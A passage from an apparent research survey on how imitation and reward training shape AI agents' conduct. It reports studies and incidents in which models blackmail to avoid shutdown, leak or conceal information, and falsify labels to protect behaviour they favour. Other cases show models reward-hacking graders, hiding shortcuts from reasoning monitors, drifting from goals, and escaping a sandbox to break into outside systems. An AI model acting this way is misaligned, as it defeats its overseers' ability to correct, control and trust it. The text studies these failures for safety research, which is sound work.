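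Later research supports the basic difference but qualifies it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning disrupts a model's internal circuits less than SFT does but learns the new task more slowly, and that divergence in outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot models learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but substantial forgetting when SFT replaces it. However, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that mixing in general text and lightly penalizing divergence from the original model cut forgetting under SFT more than sevenfold, with no loss of new learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning also lose the ability to solve some problems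 they had solved before, and that training again on their earlier successes helps.

On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on company documents mixed with ordinary chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score on following instructions from 85% to 79%. The Lab then applied on-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher, using prompts unrelated to the company. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. A developer could try the same with an agent that lost good behaviors while being trained on a new task, provided an earlier version still had them.

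### Teachers that can label everything

All these experiments rely on demonstrators that can respond to any state with almost no effort. In Li and colleagues' DAgger runs, the teacher labelled every turn of up to 2,560 trajectories, which is about 100,000 labels at 40 turns each. If a human engineer needed ten minutes to read the transcript and choose each action, the labelling would take more than eight years of full-time work. On-policy distillation would be even harder with human demonstrators, because nobody can state the probability with which they would have written each token.

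A human demonstrator might be better than these teachers at noticing that a student's reasoning has gone wrong and starting again, but none of these experiments tested that. The students practised on copies of software projects or in simulations, where a bad command harmed nobody. Apart from the checks for forgetting, the scores mostly measure whether the task succeeded.

The results apply most directly to a developer that wants a smaller model to behave like a stronger one it already has. A developer training its strongest model has no stronger model to provide the labels. It can use earlier versions or specialized models as teachers, but it needs another source of labels for behavior that none of them has learned.

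## Experiments on teaching good conduct by demonstration

A developer whose strongest model misbehaves has no better model for it to copy. The developer can instead have the model answer again with more careful instructions, delete the instructions, and train the model on the new answers. The demonstrations then come from the same model, behaving better because of the instructions. Anthropic used this method, among others, to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in tests, and *Teaching Claude why* reports which kinds of demonstration worked.

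### Tests that offer a chance to do harm

The tests grew out of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that put models into fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

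Anthropic tested whether its rewards had encouraged this conduct or its training had merely failed to prevent it. When it ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. Misconduct should have risen if the rewards encouraged blackmail, so Anthropic thinks that training on ordinary chat failed to prevent it. Anthropic suspects that the models fell back on stories about badly behaved AIs from their pretraining data. Misconduct was also much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the models had apparently learned to associate good conduct with the character they play in chat.

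Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap when testing two models with and without tools under the same rules for financial transactions. Across 1,500 scenarios, both models always followed the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

### Correct actions with and without reasons

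Anthropic first tried training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated the scenarios and responded to them, and a judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not misbehaved. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which totaled 30 million tokens, reduced its average misconduct rate on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

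Anthropic then generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. The actions were again correct, but the responses included more explanation of the reasons for them. Misconduct fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the difference wasn't due to the amount of data.

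Two of the published examples show what the extra instructions changed. Without them, an assistant that inspects fishing boats compares its methods with a rival system's at length, then adds that it won't sabotage the rival. With the instructions, an assistant threatened by an unfair performance measure rules out falsifying the data, explains what is wrong with the measure and decides to object through proper channels.

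Anthropic concludes that the reasons matter more than the actions, which makes sense because different policies can produce the same actions. A transcript in which an agent doesn't sabotage its rival could come from an agent that objects to sabotage or from one that never considered it. The plain transcripts may also have taught the model little new, since it already behaved well in 78% of test runs and the judge selected more examples of the same behavior.

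### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only defensive measures that are easy to reverse.

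Models trained on three million tokens of such chats did as well on the tests as models trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the tests and included ethical reasoning. The chat-trained models also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
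| Near-test dilemmas, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test dilemmas, correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. After Claude drafted a reply, a second copy of Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, the advice data hardly helped. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised misconduct only to 2%.

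Training a model on dilemmas close to those in a test can also make the test useless as a warning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on the dilemmas. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

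### Documents and stories

Anthropic also tried to change a model's default behavior in situations its training doesn't cover. It took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on machine-written blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. After some generic chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

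Training on documents taught the model the contents of the constitution better than training on chats with the same information. Anthropic suggests that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. A chat full of unfamiliar facts might therefore teach it that the assistant makes things up. The document training did not fully succeed, since the model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

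Anthropic tested whether the gains last by giving four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's summary, the versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test whether good conduct survives rewards that favour harmful behaviour. Anthropic does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

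Adding variety to the reinforcement learning also made scores on the tests improve slightly faster. Anthropic took chats containing harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its tests cover a finite set of failures, that its experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and that it does not fully understand why documents work better than chats.

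### Which kind of imitation failed

Most of these gains came from supervised training. The advice data was used for supervised fine-tuning, and the documents were used for training similar to pretraining. Both are forms of behavioural cloning. Anthropic's results are evidence against narrow demonstrations of correct actions, but not against imitation in general, because better demonstrations, still offline, removed nearly all the measured misconduct.

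The failure was also a coverage gap, not learner-induced shift. The testers showed the model the incriminating emails, so a perfectly behaved demonstrator in its place would have read them too, and the failure required no earlier mistake by the model. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an agent's conduct gets worse as its mistakes accumulate, and an agent that scores 0% on them could still behave worse as a long task goes on.

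### The same demonstrations, different values

An experiment on cheese preferences shows how little demonstrations alone can determine about the values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of documents about its supposed values. Both sets described the same taste in cheese, but one attributed it to a concern for affordability and the other to a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

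The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The chats fit both values equally well, so the copies could learn which value lay behind them only from the documents.

Li and colleagues used the same two-stage method on the agentic misalignment tests, with documents about why an AI shouldn't put its own survival or goals first. The demonstrations were short chats without tools. The table gives misconduct rates for two 32-billion-parameter models.

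| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents and demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

When Li and colleagues raised the number of examples for Qwen3-32B towards 80,000, demonstrations with reasoning brought misconduct close to zero without the documents. On this test, the documents may mainly have reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A harder test might again show a difference between the methods.

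The experiments also compared ways of writing the documents. When the documents gave only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to permit a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind each rule cut the rate to 2%, and adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash and had more success with demonstrations than documents. Training on single replies to requests for advice improved the model's conduct in tests with tools and in conversations where another model pressured it for five turns. Documents helped on most tests, but the team spent weeks getting them to work, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. Some early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

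The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each demonstration the team wrote was reasonable. But too many of them called for a clarifying question, so the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### When later training disagrees

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later data can undo the effect of training on documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

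The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with examples of choosing the cheapest crew in violation of the charter, and repeated the training. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

Documents were also an unreliable substitute for missing demonstrations. When the demonstrations left out two of the charter's seven clauses, documents about those clauses raised the model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%. In a second setting, an imaginary programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in simple artificial settings, and they expect that large developers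 have better methods. Their results still suggest that 49 good examples in 50 may not be enough if the fiftieth points to a simpler rule that explains all 50.

Rewards can also undo character training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach a 20-billion-parameter model a constitution that forbids helping with serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. After 120 steps, the two models' rates were about the same. Character training also didn't stop the model from learning reward hacking on coding tasks.

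Before 92% of its harmful answers, the character-trained model generated an argument that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The other model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Evidently, a model that has learned to reason about its rules can use that skill to get round them once doing so is rewarded.

Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to contradict the findings of Anthropic and of Li and colleagues. But the reasons in Khursheed and colleagues' constitution were peculiar. It justified avoiding harm by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Someone who doubts that argument in a particular case has no other reason to refuse, so I consider the result weak evidence against teaching ethical reasons.

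### Agents that drift from their goal

Conduct can also change during a single task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage an imaginary investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue one goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low, then showed it emails and news articles that favored an opposing goal, such as higher profits, without ordering it to change course. They measured drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those it made in a run without this pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

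When the instructions only briefly stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

The task was harder when the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then go back to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini did badly after only 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to the original goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

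Arike and colleagues tested why length mattered. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

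### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Newer models resist this pressure when they work alone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps when models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B were given the same task.

Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from the original goal for 30 steps. The instructions still stated that goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept going in the wrong direction and usually drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

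After a longer handover that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal.

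Models that followed their original instructions in a simpler test, where a user's message directly contradicted them, didn't reliably resist drift. Qwen3-235B did well on that test but inherited drift easily. The results also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes in a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to put patients in order. The handover under pressure in the trading task used just one GPT-4o mini transcript, so another transcript might have given different results.

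### How far drift resembles compounding error

Inherited drift resembles self-conditioning, since bad actions in the input make further bad actions more likely. A past mistake also persists in the state of the world, here in the shares an agent has already bought, and with ALVINN in the car's position on the road.

In the trading task, the newer models hardly ever departed from the demonstrator's behavior by themselves, but several were slow to return to it when they took over after someone else had departed from it. A company could create this problem by having a cheap model start a job and a stronger one finish it.

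The resemblance is limited because the agent's early purchases in the goal-switching task were correct when it made them, and became a bad example only when the goal changed. An agent whose goal stays the same can benefit from copying its earlier behaviour, and Arike and colleagues suggest that this is why clear instructions worked so well against pressure alone. Neither study measured how total harm grows with task length, so they don't show whether the growth is linear or quadratic.

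Chen and colleagues treat goal drift as separate from a loss of accuracy, and they point to a cause that doesn't involve copying. The software around an agent often compresses a long history to save space, which can silently remove an instruction such as never to email customers. The agent may then break that rule without any mistake in its reasoning.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. This makes it hard to catch while it is happening. One possible remedy is to train models on transcripts in which a better demonstrator takes over after things have gone wrong, as Lauffer and colleagues did for coding. The two trading studies only tested existing models, so they don't show whether this remedy would work for conduct.

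### Failures that remain

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on its original blackmail test. To look for other failures, Lynch and colleagues ran simulated deployments of 14 models from six developers. One model secretly disabled part of an experiment it objected to, and others helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. After its own attempts to contact outsiders failed, another model helped a hesitant employee reveal confidential safety results.

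Some Claude models also gave false labels when judging transcripts of another model. They did this most often when told that a truthful label would train away behaviour they approved of, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance. Several still did it when they could decline to answer.

These cases don't show how often models would behave this way in real use, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Most comparisons also used only 20 runs per model, and some models said they suspected they were being tested.

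In several of the failures, models noticed a real ethical problem and then acted on their own judgment, secretly or without permission, when they could have refused openly. The experiments show that training on ethical reasoning has to cover what to do after reaching an ethical conclusion as well as how to reach one, but they leave open whether such training makes this behavior more likely.

The investor scenario shows why that is difficult. GPT-5.5 helped the founder conceal the payment in some runs and refused in others. In at least one run, it used his laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should refuse in this situation, and must neither help with the fraud nor act as an enforcer against it. Demonstrations that taught only suspicion of the founder could reduce concealment while making unauthorised warnings more common.

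## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for its own behaviour: experiments and incident reports

A developer who has no demonstrations of the right behaviour can instead score what the model does. The model then trains in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations often leave out. But a model trained to score highly will also learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

### Labels, approval and outcomes

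How strongly training pushes a model towards those errors depends on what the feedback measures. Take an agent that has to repair a program.

In interactive imitation, a demonstrator labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the agent does best by matching the demonstrator. If the demonstrator deletes a failing test in one task out of a hundred, the agent will learn to do so about as often, but it gains nothing by doing so more often. On-policy distillation is similar, although its scores can favour repetitive text.

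A judge can instead rate each action the agent proposes. The agent then earns more reward by finding actions the judge prefers to the demonstrator's. Some of these will be better, but others will only look better, such as deleting a test and giving a persuasive reason for it.

An outcome reward scores the finished attempt, for example by whether the tests pass. Every sequence of actions that ends in a pass earns the same reward, even if an early step made a later check easier to fool. With 100 possible actions at each step, a judge rating single actions has 100 to rate in any one state, but an outcome reward over ten steps applies to 10²⁰ possible sequences, and training favours whichever ones score best.

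| Feedback | What scores best | Scoring errors the agent can gain from |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstrator's label for each action | Acting as the demonstrator would | Few, though it copies the demonstrator's own mistakes |
| A judge's approval of each step | The action the judge rates highest | Misjudged single actions |
| An outcome reward | Any attempt with the highest final score | Misjudged actions and combinations of actions |

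### Approving a step before seeing where it leads

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on step-by-step approval. They call reward hacking "multi-step" if it needs at least two steps that are useless for the purpose separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) train the agent to choose actions that maximize different sums:

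ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without observing what happens next. An agent at step 3 gains nothing from a high score at step 7, so training gives it no incentive to choose actions that raise later scores. It can still learn long plans, because overseers approve of steps they expect to help later, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

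Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Both methods used the same score for each step and differed only in whether later scores also counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The version trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

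In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with the same figures had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirms that it was using nationality. The MONA version did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

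The third setting was a grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the task once it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. When the approval was accurate, an agent that optimized only one step pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but at some intermediate horizons it still performed well without hacking.

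Human demonstrators could provide the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as the demonstrator if the approval equals the total reward the demonstrator would expect to earn from the next state onwards. Choosing the best single action and letting the demonstrator finish can't be worse than letting the demonstrator do everything, and the same is true at each later step. The agent can therefore surpass its demonstrator, unlike a perfect imitator. However, doing well here means earning the specified reward, including any errors in it.

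### How the approval can fail

The approval must not depend on what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each loan summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The hacking came back because the agent learned to sway the copy with the tone of its summaries. AggreVaTe's labels, which record the cost incurred when the demonstrator takes over and finishes the task, have the same weakness if the cost is flawed and the learner can influence the demonstrator.

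MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks either. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also mislead the overseer about a single action, so steps have to be small. For an agent with access to payments, even one command may be too large for the overseer to judge.

Training with MONA also makes a system less capable in some ways. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it. Because of this loss of ability, and because developers could usually detect and correct the hacks of early 2025 systems, they advised against using MONA on those systems. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about how much ability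 would be lost on a task of several hundred turns.

### Habits that rise along with the reward

Outcome rewards can strengthen habits that no one chose to reward. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave each action a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a separate trait, which did not affect the reward. Reinforcement learning made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality. It could not change the frequency of a trait that none of the actions had.

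The paper describes these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with relative success. Imagine that an agent thinks about how its work will be graded in 20% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training reweights attempts by their success, the habit's share after one round is

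0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

After ten such rounds it is about 94%. The calculation is the same if the habit only happens to occur on easier tasks. It is also the same for a good habit, such as checking a backup, if the habit is correlated with success.

Rewards select from habits the model learned in earlier stages of training. Pretraining text, for instance, includes many examples of people trying to score well on a test rather than do the underlying task well.

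Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Someone has to choose a trait and measure how often it occurs, so the framework can't detect a habit that nobody thought to look for.

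*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four artificial environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating how likely their answers were to be right or editing a score they could access. In some cases the usual measure of performance stayed level or improved as the shortcut became more common, so developers can't necessarily rely on a falling score to detect the problem. Some shortcuts also carried over into later training or became harder to remove.

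### Whether a model aims at its grader

A model can succeed at almost any task by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what the developer intended.

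To test whether a model was following the grader or users, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. Documents that covered only the grader's preferences gave misleading results, because models inferred that everyone else shared them.

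The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

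Another version of the test measured honesty. The agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents describing a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before training on any documents was close to 87%, so its honesty after training on the honesty documents seems to have depended largely on believing that honesty would score well.

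These results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend, although they examined several other explanations for the trend and found none adequate. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce this effect, and it isn't yet clear which differences between the two models matter.

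Højmark and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter open model that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it with rewards for passing tests. On one question of coding style, its gap in favour of the grader over users was 83 percentage points, up from 29 in the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

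Imitation can have the same effect. To check their method, the researchers had also used supervised fine-tuning to train another version of the same model on transcripts in which it acted to please its grader. Its gap on the same question was 81 points. They chose those demonstrations deliberately to produce a tendency that had been an unintended result of training with rewards. But a new model could also learn to seek reward if a developer fine-tunes it on transcripts from an older model that had learned to do so.

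Models that learn to cheat on graded tasks can also start to misbehave in other settings. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that using it isn't disobedience. OpenAI notes a similar effect without reward hacking, in which models trained to write insecure code can begin to behave badly in unrelated settings.

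### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer who reads about a planned shortcut there may want to penalize it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would have overestimated its success, and Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result from OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they applied such a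 penalty on purpose, their model learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat.

A penalty can teach a model such concealment, but the loan experiment suggests that it may also come from earlier training. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone, probably because it had tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

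Written reasoning is incomplete even without a penalty. In targeted tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in about 31% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one.

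### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers often limit reward hacking by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, an earlier version trained mostly by imitation. They usually measure the change with KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be a good predictor of forgetting. One might naturally expect a model that stays close to an imitator of decent people to behave decently too.

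Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that keeping an agent close to an imitator of people can fail to prevent unwanted behaviour. One reason is that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. If a demonstrator never forges a signature and an imperfect imitator does so 1% of the time, an agent that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

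The main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

1. Take any program that fits the demonstrator's past behaviour. Write a twin that acts in the same way until some particular event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
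2. If the event has never happened, the twin fits the record exactly as well as the original does. The imitator has no evidence against it.
3. The twin is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions, along with one technical term. If that takes 30 bits, the twin has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about a billionth.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of about a billionth to a permanent switch to reward-maximizing behaviour. An agent that makes the switch every time has a divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

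The switch adds to the total divergence only once, however long the agent continues afterwards, because the twin predicts everything the agent does next. Even a limit as low as 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, nearly five times what the switch adds.

More demonstrations hardly help. Events that have already occurred are no longer unprecedented, so the agent must wait for a slightly more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. An agent that works for months will therefore keep encountering simple events that no realistic collection of demonstrations covers.

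The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist within the limit, but not that training will find it. It also assumes an imitator that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same weakness in a real model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when a small language model judged that the student's replies sounded positive. The agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A limit of 10 nats lets the agent do in every conversation something the original would do in only about one in 22,000.

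The agents learned to say nothing. A student who gets no answer also falls silent, and an empty reply is scored as neutral, which is safer than risking an unhappy student. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence naturally continued. Another model preferred the original model's conversations to those of the agent with a 20-nat divergence budget in 89% of comparisons. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token had fallen. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because it used only a handful of agents and silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. It does show that a simple, unwanted habit can continue with very little added divergence once it has begun.

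Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a more cautious imitator, the help-seeking learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Under its assumptions, that learner almost certainly never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent within 10 nats of the learner is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. With any finite budget, the agent then can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. But nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this learner for a large language model.

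### What incident reports leave out

In 2026, OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Such reports show that failures happen outside experiments built to provoke them, but they can't identify which stage of training was responsible.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent taking a cybersecurity test left an environment that should have been isolated, exploited an unknown vulnerability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what its models could do.

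The log of commands is compatible with several explanations of the agent's behaviour. Outcome rewards could have taught it to finish a task by any available route. It could also have learned from pretraining text, which includes many accounts of people breaking into computers, or from demonstrations, which may have contained determined attempts to get round obstacles. Learner-induced shift is another possibility, if a small early mistake led the agent into a situation with no good precedent in its training data. The relaxed restrictions and faulty isolation, which are not stages of training, also contributed.

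The stages also interact. Imitation may have made a habit possible and rewards may then have made it common, in which case it would be wrong to blame either stage alone. To separate their effects, a developer would have to save the model after each stage and run every version many times in a copy of the same situation, much as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A published incident report usually describes one run of the finished model. It also doesn't say how many similar runs had no problems, so it can't show whether failures become more frequent as tasks get longer.

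### Better rewards

Rewards don't have to spoil a model's conduct, because developers can improve them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when its reward depended on how alarming they were, and to state conclusions it hadn't established when its reward depended on reporting a behaviour the researchers had planted.

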